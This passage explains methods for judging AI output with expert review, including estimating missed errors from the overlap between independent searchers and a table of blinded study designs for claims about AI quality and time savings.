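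The hardest claim to support is that an output has no hidden error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found that checking a specific proposed error is easier than deciding whether a whole solution is valid, so one group can search for errors while another checks each proposal. The searchers should work separately, partly because the overlap between their lists helps to estimate how many errors they missed. If one finds 12 real errors, another finds 10 and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. They have found 16 between them, leaving an estimated four. The true number is probably higher, since both searchers tend to find the obvious errors. If the second searcher had seen the first one's list, the overlap could not be used to estimate what they missed.

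A search that finds no real errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose searchers catch 80% of the errors an evaluator planted and find no real ones in 60 randomly chosen outputs. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of all such outputs could still contain an error, and more if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

| Claim | Who sees what, and when | What to report |
|---|---|---|
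| The AI equals an expert | Experts work without seeing AI output. Other experts compare the unlabelled results in random order, without earlier scores. A random subset of graders solve the task first. | Wins, ties and losses; how often graders agree; how the experts were chosen; the correction from the subset and its margin of error |
| The AI saves time | One group works unaided. A second, randomly assigned group gets the AI's output at the start. Graders who don't know the group score the finished work. | Total human hours, including checking and redoing; the quality of both groups' work; tasks that people refused or abandoned |
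| The output is acceptable | Experts write and freeze a rubric before seeing any output. Graders score each output alone, with human work mixed in and sources hidden. They see other scores or comments only after recording their own. | The share of AI and human work that passes; first and final scores; any later change to the rubric and its effect |
| The output contains no hidden error | Several searchers work separately, and some solve the task first. Other experts then check each proposed error without knowing who found it. | Errors found; the share of planted errors caught; the overlap between searchers; an upper limit on the error rate |
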